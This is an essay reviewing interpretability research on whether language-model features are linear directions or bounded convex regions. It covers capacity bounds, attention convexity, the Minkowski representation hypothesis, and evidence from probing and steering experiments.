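The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda used this point against a proposal that the meaningful units of a network are polytopes, flat-sided regions within which the network computes a single linear function. Under that proposal, rescaling an activation changes its meaning if it moves the activation into a different polytope. The scaling factor would also be hard for a model to control, because it depends on every feature present at once. Nanda suggested that training should therefore strongly favour directions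 over polytopes.

The proposal's defenders found this reasonable, but replied that a region can also be unchanged by rescaling. If all of a polytope's sides pass through the origin, it is a cone that extends outwards without limit, and multiplying an activation inside it by a positive number never moves the activation outside. The defenders regarded such polytopes as essentially directions, and said they did not know how strong the effect of normalisation was in practice.

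With RMSNorm, an attention or MLP part receives the same input for an activation x as for 2x, so any region it can detect in the residual stream must be a cone. That rules out our triangle as it stands, but not a narrow cone. Rescaling turns a cone into a patch on a sphere, and a direction plus a threshold picks out a round patch. For instance, the points on a unit sphere within 20 degrees of a unit vector are those whose dot product with it is at least about 0.94. Normalisation therefore rules out regions defined by distance from the origin, but makes round regions and thresholded directions harder to tell apart.

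Distance also has some effect. Each part adds its output to the activation before normalisation, and the same output turns a long activation less than a short one. Adding (0, 1) turns (2, 0) by about 27 degrees but (4, 0) by only about 14. Another participant in the same online discussion suggested that at least some GPT-2 models have one direction with a very large magnitude, which might preserve information about scale. If one coordinate is always 100, the total length hardly changes when another rises from 2 to 4, so normalisation divides the 2 and the 4 by almost the same amount and the second value remains about twice the first.

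Braun lists normalisation among the reasons to expect directions, though he also cites work suggesting that layer normalisation and superposition can lead features to share a direction or spread over curved surfaces. Normalisation is therefore a reason to expect that a model won't store features by distance, but it doesn't show that each feature has its own direction.

### How many features fit

The number of features that fit depends on how the model reads them. If any decoder is allowed, the answer comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. Classical results show that if at most k of m features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover every combination exactly. The decoder has to find the list of feature strengths with the smallest total among all those that would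 produce the activation.

A linear readout can't search for the combination of features that produced an activation. Garg and colleagues prove that if the readout must work for every combination of k features out of m, the required number of dimensions grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that growth of k² log m is enough. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition remains possible, but doubling the number of features present together roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

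Take a million features with at most 20 present, each either 0 or 1, and allow an error of up to 0.5 in each reading. Garg and colleagues' construction uses random directions whose dot products with one another are all below 0.5/20 = 0.025. Even if all the false readings had the same sign, they would then add up to less than 0.5. For a 99% chance that the random directions meet this condition, their proof uses

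(2 / 0.025²) × (2 ln 1,000,000 − ln 0.01) ≈ 103,000 dimensions

This is far more than the roughly 4,000 that Saurez and colleagues treat as typical. For ordinary compressed sensing, k ln(m/k) is only about 216, but the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant.

A guarantee for every combination may be more than a language model needs. False readings with random signs mostly cancel, so their total tends to grow with the square root of k rather than with k itself. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses this to bound the dimensions needed for one given combination of features. With the same numbers, a 1% chance of failure and no noise, his formula gives

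(2 × 20 / 0.5²) × ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.01) ≈ 3,060 dimensions

which would fit into a model with 4,000. With 40 features present, the figure is about 6,100, compared with about 413,000 for the guarantee that covers every combination. RMSNorm makes no difference to this comparison, because it rescales the true reading and the interference by the same factor.

The lower figure depends on the assumption that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. Real features violate this assumption. "Christmas" and "December" often appear together, and Vompa notes that giving them similar directions can make both easier to read. He argues that an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" needs tighter control of interference because it lacks this benefit. His experiments support the formula, but they also used randomly generated vectors rather than activations from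 a language model.

A nonlinear function after the dot product doesn't necessarily remove the limit. Garg and colleagues show that a neuron with an offset and a steadily increasing activation function faces the same lower bound as a linear readout if it must detect its feature in every combination. But it can do much better than a linear readout on average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two sparse features that share a single dimension, with one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative number. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout explains nearly all the variance of each, while the best linear readout explains only half. The ReLU still fails when both features are present at equal strength, because they cancel to zero. This is rare enough to have little effect on the average, but it means the readout doesn't work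 for every combination.

Directions have room for a very large number of features, but this doesn't show that a trained model keeps them linearly readable. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do the kind of iterative, nonlinear decoding used in compressed sensing. A model that decoded this way could pack its features too densely for a linear probe or an ordinary SAE to read. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that even if the next layer decodes linearly, it may not use the ideal readout vectors that the capacity theorems assume.

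Saurez and colleagues make the stronger claim that limited space forces tokens to share feature directions. They argue that about 50,000 tokens can't each have a perpendicular direction in 4,000 dimensions, so the best solution is to build tokens from a smaller set of shared features. "Cat" and "dog", for example, would share a direction for "mammal". But their proof compares this solution only with one in which every token has its own perpendicular direction. With superposition, each token could instead have its own nearly perpendicular direction, because 50,000 of these fit easily into 4,000 dimensions. The shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't force tokens to share features, though sharing may still be useful because it reflects what words have in common.

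All of these bounds also assume that the model stores its features as a linear sum, and they cover only how it can read them back. Garg and colleagues leave open when a linear readout could recover features stored in some other way, as bounded regions would have to be.

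## Why would the same architecture produce convex regions?

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output always lies within their convex hull. The heads that supply a linear interface in the argument for directions therefore also confine part of each activation to a convex region. *Into the Rabbit Hull* bases its alternative to the LRH, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, on this fact. Fel and colleagues offer it as a working hypothesis and don't claim that it contradicts the LRH. Its scope depends on how much the averaging still constrains the activation after the rest of the transformer adds its own terms.

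### Archetypes, tiles and block-convex codes

The hypothesis starts from a dictionary of archetypes, which are landmark points in activation space. There are many more archetypes than dimensions, and each belongs to exactly one group, called a tile. The convex hull of a tile's archetypes is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube.

Two conditions link the tiles to the activations of a layer. The set of all activations must be the Minkowski sum of the polytopes. Each single activation must also have a "block-convex code", meaning that it is a sum of contributions from a few tiles, and each contribution is a weighted average of that tile's archetypes. With two active tiles,

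activation = (z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃) + (y₁b₁ + y₂b₂)

where the a's are the archetypes of one tile and the b's those of the other. No weight is negative, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1, and y₁ + y₂ = 1.

In the rabbit example, the animal tile might have weights of 0.8 on "rabbit" and 0.2 on "fox", and the position tile 0.9 on "left" and 0.1 on "right". The weights in each tile sum to 1, so raising "rabbit" to 0.9 lowers "fox" to 0.1 but doesn't change the position weights. The LRH, as Fel and colleagues define it, also requires nearly perpendicular directions, whereas archetypes in one tile can lie close together.

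Taken literally, the two conditions are hard to satisfy together. A Minkowski sum takes one point from every tile, but the code uses only a few tiles. A tile can be left out only if its polytope contains the origin and so can contribute zero. Even then, the full sum of many polytopes will usually contain points that need nearly all of them. A later version of the paper loosens the first condition by allowing a union of sums, one for each selection of tiles. Then each piece is convex, but the layer's activations as a whole may not be.

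The 2026 conference version has a third condition. If we record the weights for many activations and tabulate which archetypes occur together, the table should fall into blocks that match the tiles. The later version leaves this out of the definition and treats it as a consequence of having tiles.

### From attention weights to a sum of polytopes

Fel and colleagues derive the geometry from attention in three steps, starting with a single head. Softmax gives positive weights α₁, α₂, α₃, … that sum to one, and the head outputs α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …, where the v's are the value vectors. By definition, this output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors.

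The head produces a given set of positive weights when its scores equal the logarithms of those weights, plus any constant shared by all the scores, which softmax ignores. For example, scores of 0 and ln 3 ≈ 1.1 give weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the head can approach the edges and corners of the hull but never reach them.

This works if a suitable query can produce any given set of scores, which is the condition that Fel and colleagues attach to the result. All the scores in a head are dot products of one query with the keys, so a query with 64 entries can vary them in at most 64 independent ways. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, which allows one more token, so the condition can hold for at most 65 tokens. DINOv2 processes 261 per image. Other weights may still produce some of the outputs, since different weights can give the same average,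 but the proof no longer guarantees it.

In the second step, the head's output passes through the output matrix. Any affine map, meaning a matrix W followed by an offset b, preserves weighted averages:

W(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) + b = α₁(Wv₁ + b) + α₂(Wv₂ + b)

The two sides are equal because α₁ + α₂ = 1, so α₁b + α₂b = b. The landmarks move, but their weights stay the same.

Normalisation is not affine, because its scaling factor depends on the activation. For example, the point halfway between the landmarks (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71. Rescaling it to length one gives about (0.71, 0.71), which is off the segment between the landmarks because its weights on them sum to about 1.41 instead of 1. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that many normalisation layers become affine once training is over and their statistics are fixed. That is true of some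 kinds, but layer normalisation and RMSNorm compute a new scaling factor for every activation, even after training.

The third step adds the heads together. Suppose head 1 attends to two tokens with values (0, 0) and (2, 0), head 2 has values (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the output matrices change nothing. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, head 1 outputs

0.25 × (0, 0) + 0.75 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0)

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, head 2 outputs (0, 0.5). The model adds this to head 1's output of (1.5, 0) and gets (1.5, 0.5). As the weights vary, head 1's output covers a horizontal segment of length 2 and head 2's covers a vertical segment of length 1. The Minkowski sum of these segments is a 2-by-1 rectangle, and the model's output can reach every point in it except the border. Each head is a tile in this sum, and the attention weights are the code. With more heads and more tokens, the same reasoning gives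 a sum of larger polytopes.

Attention often concentrates on a few tokens. Fel and colleagues bound how far a head's output can be from the value vector of its top-scoring token. If that token's score is 5 points higher than each of four others, the distance is at most 4 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.027 of the largest distance between any two value vectors, so the output is almost at a corner. With 260 other tokens, the same lead gives no useful bound, because the top token gets only about 36% of the weight. If a head attends to different small groups of tokens in different cases, its outputs fill a union of smaller polytopes. Sharp attention therefore makes landmarks more prominent but the overall set less likely to be convex.

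### Bounded directions as a special case

The rectangle is just as easy to describe with directions. The point (1.5, 0.5) has a strength of 1.5 along (1, 0) and 0.5 along (0, 1), and the two strengths vary independently. The only difference from the usual LRH formula is that the first strength can't exceed 2 and the second can't exceed 1.

More generally, the MRH formula becomes the LRH formula with a cap on each strength if every tile has two archetypes, the origin and the point Md, where d is a unit vector and M is the maximum strength. A weight of z on the second archetype contributes zMd, which is the direction d at a strength between 0 and M. A feature with zero strength is a tile that contributes nothing, so a sparse set of features becomes a small set of active tiles. If neither archetype is at the origin, the only difference is a fixed offset, which most versions of the LRH allow.

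Every feature in a real transformer has some maximum strength on ordinary text, so a tile with two archetypes can't distinguish the accounts without steering beyond that maximum, but a tile with three or more can. Suppose a single head attends to three tokens with values (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The convex hull of these values is a triangle that covers half of the rectangle that two independent directions with the same maximums would fill. The point (1.5, 0.5) is in the rectangle but outside the triangle. To produce it, the head would need a weight of 0.75 on the second value and 0.5 on the third, a total of 1.25. Attention weights must sum to 1, so increasing the weight on one of these values limits how much the other can have.

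The MRH therefore adds to the LRH a budget within each tile, and a layer supports the MRH over the LRH only where features share a budget.

### Linear classifiers and ReLU neurons

Tětková and colleagues identify three sources of convexity in neural networks, including attention and the output layer. They prove in a few steps that a linear classifier has convex decision regions, even with a softmax.

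Let the layer give class k the score aₖ(x) = wₖ · x. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them all by the same total, which leaves their order unchanged, so class k has the highest probability exactly when it has the highest score. Now take two points x and y where class k wins, and any point z = tx + (1 − t)y on the segment between them, with t from 0 to 1. Because the scores are linear,

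aₖ(z) = t aₖ(x) + (1 − t) aₖ(y)

and the same holds for any rival class j. Class k beats j at both x and y, so it also beats j in the weighted average. Since j was arbitrary, class k wins at z, and the region is convex.

In a language model, this means the final activations for which "tapis" is the most likely next token form a convex region. When the scores have no offsets, as in the proof, the region is unbounded. If "tapis" has the highest score at an activation, it also has the highest score at every positive multiple of that activation, so the region is a cone. Offsets can produce a bounded region. For example, if three classes on a number line have scores −x, 1 and x, the class with score 1 wins only between −1 and 1. The theorem holds for any linear classifier, including one with random weights, so it can't show that training favoured convex features.

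ReLU neurons are the remaining source. A single ReLU neuron is positive on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other, so it detects a half-space, and several neurons together can detect the overlap of several half-spaces. The triangle with corners (1, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 0), which a linear probe mistook for a direction, takes three neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(1 − x)
n₂ = ReLU(x + 2y − 3)
n₃ = ReLU(x − 2y − 3)

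Each neuron is zero on the inner side of one edge and grows with distance beyond it, so the sum n₁ + n₂ + n₃ is zero inside the triangle and positive everywhere else. The sum is 0 at (2, 0), which is inside the triangle. Outside it, the sum is 2 at (−1, 0), 1 at (2, 1) and 4 at (5, 0), where the probe's score was highest. An MLP can therefore detect that steering has pushed an activation out of the far side of the triangle, which no single dot product can do.

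If the MLP then adds 1 − (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) times a fixed vector u to the residual stream, the coefficient it adds is 1 inside the triangle and less than 1 outside. The next layer can detect this with a dot product and a threshold. So the feature is a bounded region before the MLP and a direction after it, and whether a researcher found a region or a direction would depend on which side of the MLP they measured.

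*Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* describes a small network trained to separate a disc from the ring around it. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons, each with a straight boundary in the plane. Neurons in the next layer have straight boundaries in the first layer's output space, which let the network build more complicated shapes in the original plane.

A bounded polytope needs at least one more side than it has dimensions, so bounding a region in all 4,000 dimensions of a residual stream would take at least 4,001 neurons of this kind, out of about 16,000 in the MLP. A model could use fewer neurons if it bounded a feature in two or three dimensions and left it unbounded in the others, which gives a convex region shaped like an endless prism.

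Depth also weakens the argument. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes paths that take one neuron from each hidden layer, and the set of inputs for which every neuron on a path is active. In an ordinary ReLU network, this set can be disconnected. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are points on a line, and a path is active only from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5. Tětková and colleagues also note that a deep enough MLP can approximate a decision region of any shape, including one made of separate pieces.

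Yadav and colleagues then built a network in which a linear function of the input switches each neuron on or off. Each path through this network is active on the overlap of several half-spaces, one per hidden layer, and that overlap is a convex region. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, the network reached 73.2% accuracy on new images, against 72.17% for a comparable ReLU network and 40.79% for a purely linear one. With a larger architecture, it did slightly worse than ReLU. Convex features were therefore enough for this task, and the researchers hypothesise that ReLU networks learn in a similar way. But the convex regions are in the space of input images rather than in activation space, and none of these networks is a transformer.

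### What the derivation leaves out

The proof for attention fixes the value vectors and varies the attention weights. In a running transformer, the value vectors depend on the input, so each text has its own polytopes. Suppose a head's value vectors are (0, 0) and (2, 0) for one text and (0, 3) and (0, 4) for another. Its outputs lie on two separate segments, whose union isn't convex. The MRH, however, requires one dictionary of archetypes for all inputs.

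The gap is smaller within a single image. Every patch in an image transformer like DINOv2 can attend to every other, so a head computes 261 different averages of the same 261 value vectors. In a language model that predicts the next token, each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the hull available to a head grows as the text goes on and starts over with each new text.

Normalisation does confine a head's value vectors to the same region for all texts. With RMSNorm, every activation that a head reads lies on a sphere before the learned scales apply. Those scales and the value matrix are linear, so they map the sphere into an ellipsoid that contains all of the head's value vectors and their averages. But an ellipsoid has no corners that could serve as archetypes. A transformer with random weights also has such regions, and its heads also output weighted averages, so neither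 fact shows what a model has learned.

The residual stream also contains the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers added. For a single input, this existing activation only shifts the polytope. But it varies between inputs, so the shape formed by the activations across many inputs depends on what earlier layers added as well as on the shape of the latest polytope.

MLPs add a different kind of term. ReLU activations are never negative, but they don't have to sum to one, so one neuron's activation can increase without another's decreasing. This term has the form of the LRH, with one direction per neuron. One could still fit it into the MRH by giving every neuron its own tile, a segment from the origin to the neuron's largest contribution. Each tile would be a bounded direction, and our example model would need 16,000 more tiles per layer.

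Activations can always be enclosed in this way, because any bounded set of points fits inside some polytope, such as a large enough box. The MRH becomes informative only if a few archetypes are enough to reconstruct the activations accurately. That would be a real finding, because in a space with many dimensions a random point almost never falls in the convex hull of a small number of others. Fel and colleagues report preliminary evidence that about ten archetypes per image are enough for DINOv2.

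The proofs limit where activations can be, but even for a small polytope they don't establish what each part of that space represents. The corners of a head's hull are the value vectors of particular tokens. When the final "le" in "le chat dort sur le" attends to "chat", the corresponding corner is whatever the head copies from "chat" in that sentence, which might be its gender, its position or a mixture of several things. Nothing in the derivation makes that corner an archetype of "animal" or implies that nearby points share a feature.

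DINOv2's training may help supply meaningful landmarks. Two output heads, used only in training and unrelated to attention, each score an activation against 128,000 learned prototypes and apply a softmax to the scores. Fel and colleagues suggest that this favours activations that mix a few prototypes. This is plausible, but the softmax only measures how well an activation matches each prototype, and the activation does not have to be an average of them. A language model has no such prototypes, and its closest counterpart is the vocabulary entries it scores at the last layer.

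### One set of activations, several decompositions

Fel and colleagues show that even if the MRH is true of a layer, knowing the exact shape of the whole set of activations is generally not enough to recover the polytopes that produced it.

Their proof uses the support function of a convex set, which gives, for each direction u, the largest dot product of u with any point in the set. When we add two sets, their support functions also add, because the furthest point of the sum in a given direction is the sum of the furthest points of each set. Splitting a set into a Minkowski sum therefore means splitting its support function into a sum of support functions, and there is usually more than one way to do that. For a rectangle, they cut one of the two segments into shorter pieces. The segment of length 2 in our example is the sum of segments of length 0.5 and 1.5, or of any two lengths that add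 up to 2.

This example is rather mild, since all the pieces point the same way and a researcher would still find the right direction. The ambiguity is more serious for a hexagon, which can be a sum of three segments or of two triangles. If its corners are (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 1), the three segments run:

- from (0, 0) to (1, 0)
- from (0, 0) to (0, 1)
- from (0, 1) to (1, 0)

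One triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In the direction (1, 1), for instance, the hexagon reaches 3, which is the sum of the three segments' reaches (1 each) and also of the two triangles' reaches (1 and 2). The segments describe three features that vary independently, apart from a fixed offset, while the triangles describe two groups of three competing alternatives. The same set of activations can therefore be described by a list of directions or by a list of regions.

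Even a researcher who knows the tiles can't always tell from an activation which features are present. With the three segments, the point (1, 1) could be the far end of the first segment plus the start of the third, or the far end of the second plus the far end of the third, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the first feature was present.

The general proof's conclusion is slightly too broad. The proof assumes we can subtract any support function that is nowhere larger than the original, but the remainder must also be a support function, and often it isn't. A triangle, for example, splits only into smaller triangles of the same shape, apart from shifts, so its alternatives are all as mild as the rectangle's. The hexagon shows that serious ambiguity can occur, but how often it occurs depends on the polytopes.

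The result also concerns only the outline of the set. Real data also show how often each activation occurs, and three independent features would usually fill the hexagon differently from two groups of alternatives. Using these frequencies requires assumptions about how features are distributed, such as independence. A researcher can also record each head's output while the model runs. In the rectangle example, this would give the separate outputs (1.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which can't be recovered from their sum (1.5, 0.5) alone. This helps most if each head handles its own group of concepts, which the proofs don't establish.

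### Linear in the values, convex in the weights

Every attention head's output is linear in the values when the attention weights are fixed, and moves within a convex hull when the values are fixed and the weights vary. The theorem about linear interfaces relies on the first property, and the derivation of the MRH relies on the second.

We can see both at once by following a single feature. Suppose the value vectors carry "French" along a direction w, at a strength of 2 for "sur", 1 for "chat" and 0 for the other three tokens. With weights of 0.6 on "sur", 0.3 on "chat" and 0.1 on the rest, the head's output has a strength along w of

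0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5

The feature is still a direction after the averaging, and a linear probe can read it. But no choice of weights can raise its strength above 2, the value for "sur". The output matrix can enlarge the result afterwards, though only by the same factor in every context.

Whether an intervention runs into this limit depends on what it changes. If researchers alter only the attention weights, "French" levels off at the strength of the strongest token, as the region account predicts. If they keep the weights fixed and add a multiple of w to every value vector, the strength grows by that multiple, as the direction account predicts. Researchers usually add a steering vector to the residual stream, where it can change the queries, keys and values together, and normalisation limits all three.

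## What do probes and interventions show about directions?

Researchers have found directions for dozens of features in trained transformers, and they have often changed a model's output by pushing activations along them. But most of these experiments used a single steering strength or didn't steer at all, and a bounded region could have produced the same results. Studies that increase the strength step by step are more informative, but their results are mixed, partly because strong steering also ruins the text, which makes the feature hard to measure.

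### Black and white, mine and yours

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The model saw only lists of moves, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

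In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned this conclusion by labelling each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were 90.9 to 99.6% accurate, depending on the layer, compared with 62.2 to 75.0% for black, white and empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for the new labels work even on a version of the model with only one layer.

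A two-dimensional example shows why the labels matter. Suppose we describe a disc on one tile with two coordinates. The first is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A black disc then lies at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates black from white, even though "mine" is a direction along the first axis.

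In this picture, black and white don't occupy separate convex regions either, because the segment between the two black points crosses the segment between the two white ones. More generally, a flat boundary can separate any two convex regions that don't overlap. The failed probes for colour are therefore as much evidence against separate convex regions as against directions.

The choice of feature can also be subjective. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of gravity with a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second may be more natural for a model that has to apply Newton's law.

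To check that Othello-GPT uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 board positions by adding a probe's vector to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Flipping a disc reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10, slightly fewer than the 0.12 of Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear method. Erasing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

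This is strong evidence that the model uses the information, and the method worked from many different starting positions. But the method would also work if "mine" were a small region far from "yours". The main experiment doesn't vary the vector's length, and a move is either legal or illegal, so the experiment can't show whether "mine" keeps getting stronger as the vector gets longer.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the Othello work to seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They found that a linear map closely aligned the board representations of different models. This suggests that the models learn similar representations of the board, but linear maps preserve both directions and convex regions, so the result doesn't help us choose between the two accounts.

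### Word pairs and the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) looked for directions in LLaMA-2 using counterfactual pairs, which are words such as "king" and "queen" that differ in one concept. Park and colleagues found directions for gender, translation, plurals and the relation between countries and capitals, among others. Lee and colleagues note that the paper didn't find one for the relation between a part and its whole.

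Park and colleagues' main theoretical contribution is the causal inner product, which makes two concepts perpendicular if one can change without the other, like gender and language. They build it from the covariance matrix C of the unembedding vectors, which measures how widely the vectors spread in each direction. If g is the average difference between the unembedding vectors for pairs like "queen" and "king", then C⁻¹g is the matching steering vector for the activation.

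Suppose the unembedding vectors have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Let the difference for gender be (2, 1) and the difference for language be (2, −1). If we steer along (2, 1), the gender score rises by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, but the language score also rises, by 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. Multiplying (2, 1) by C⁻¹ divides its first coordinate by 4, which gives (0.5, 1). Steering along this vector raises the gender score by 2 and leaves the language score unchanged.

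Yao and colleagues require this kind of conversion between probes and steering vectors before evidence about one can support the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates that puts context and word vectors in one space without changing the model's output probabilities.

However, the result doesn't show whether gender is a bounded region, because it concerns the last layer, where any transformer would pass the test. Apart from the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix makes the logits a linear function of the activation, so adding c times (0.5, 1) to the activation must raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2c, whatever the starting point and however large c is.

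The method also works only for concepts that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness doesn't correspond to any specific pair, so the method can't handle it. A pair may also differ in more than one way. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different playing cards.

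A more serious objection is to the finding that unrelated concepts are perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, applies the method to made-up categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories are just as perpendicular as real ones, and so are categories in a model with random, untrained unembedding vectors. Words for joy also score near zero on the axis for sadness, though one would expect opposites to score below zero.

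There are two reasons for this. The first is the high dimension, which also weakened Jiang and colleagues' finding about LLaMA-2. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,000 dimensions. The second is that the causal inner product rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors spread equally in every direction, which pushes them closer to perpendicular. The objection also applies to a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park et al. extend the method to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

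I would therefore give the perpendicular angles no weight.

But the objection doesn't account for the directions themselves. The differences within pairs that share a concept point in similar directions, whereas random differences would be perpendicular to one another.

### Place, time and sentiment

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of places and of works such as songs and books through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation for the last token of each name and fitted a linear regression to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a work's release date. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Gurnee and Tegmark compared these probes with nonlinear ones and concluded that the representation of space is linear.

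This result is consistent with both accounts. In Gärdenfors' theory, latitude and longitude are quality dimensions, and a concept such as "in France" is a bounded region of the plane they span. The model could represent latitude as a direction and France as a region.

Later work also suggests that dates don't have to lie along a straight line for a linear probe to read them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returns to the same data in Llama 2-7B, with 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, and fits a curve to their activations. For example, suppose the activation for time t is (t, t²). A linear probe can read t perfectly from the first coordinate. But steering from (0, 0) along the probe by adding (2, 0) gives (2, 0), while the model's activation for t = 2 is (2, 4).

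Tigges and colleagues, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), report a single sentiment direction, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. When they removed each activation's component along this direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50% would fall to about 60%. Removing the component only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, so the model seems to use punctuation to store a summary of the sentiment so far.

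This experiment shows that the model depends on the direction, but it would have given the same result if the features were regions. If positive and negative reviews occupied two separate regions at opposite ends of that direction, removing the component along it would also have erased the gap between them.

### Larger models

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested whether directions capture degrees of a feature rather than just its presence. They built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between antonyms. They compared the positions of 360 words along each axis with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

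The 32 axes weren't perpendicular. In the 70-billion-parameter model, three dimensions accounted for over 33% of the variance among them, compared with about 9% if they had all been perpendicular. Steering a word along one axis also changed the model's ratings of it on others, roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two axes. For instance, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" should make the model more likely to call it soft.

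The LRH predicts this pattern, because a push of length c along one direction changes the reading along another by c times the cosine of the angle between them. But Kozlowski and Boutyline used only one strength, a third of the activation's length, and averaged the effects over words, so their results can't show whether the effect ends at some boundary or depends on the starting point. Steering was also weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, which they attribute to greater resistance to steering.

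The best-known direction in a large commercial model is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found with an SAE in 2024. Lee and colleagues describe how increasing the feature's strength made the model write about the bridge. This effect is better evidence than the discovery of the feature, since an SAE can only return directions. However, pushing activations into a "Golden Gate Bridge" region could have the same effect. The result would count against a bounded region only if the model kept writing about the bridge when the feature was far stronger than ordinary text makes it. Other studies have reported directions for refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness.

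### What happens as the strength increases

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies how a steering vector's effect depends on its strength, α. It first analyses a simplified model in which each concept is a set of words and steering changes every word's score at a constant rate as α increases. Even so, the probability of most words rises and then falls.

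We can see why with three words. Suppose a vector for joy gives "ecstatic" a score of 2α − 4 and "happy" a score of α, while "table" stays at 2. A softmax turns these scores into the following probabilities:

| α | ecstatic | happy | table | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

As steering along a joy direction gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls because "ecstatic" overtakes it, but the total probability of joyful words keeps rising. A reversal in a single word's probability is therefore no evidence for a bounded region, and a test for one should check whether the whole concept reverses.

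Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. Individual words showed the predicted peak. To measure whole concepts, they generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The concept's frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then levelling off. Some curves departed from this shape because the model began to produce punctuation instead of words.

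They also prove that normalisation forces the output to level off. When α is very large, the steering vector swamps the rest of the activation, and the model gives the same output for every prompt. The plateau alone is therefore weak evidence, but the concept's survival there is informative. Suppose activations with a feature normally lie near (1, 3) and those without it near (−1, 3), so the steering vector is (2, 0). After normalisation, those with the feature point about 18 degrees to the right of vertical. Strong steering turns them about 70 degrees further, until they are almost horizontal. If the feature were a small patch around its usual position, the concept should have faded.

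This favours directions, although a model steered towards joy may produce words such as "joyful" without writing joyfully. The residual stream carries the steering vector straight to the unembedding matrix, which can make such words more likely whatever the layers in between do with it. At a steering strength of 200, the most likely next words for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

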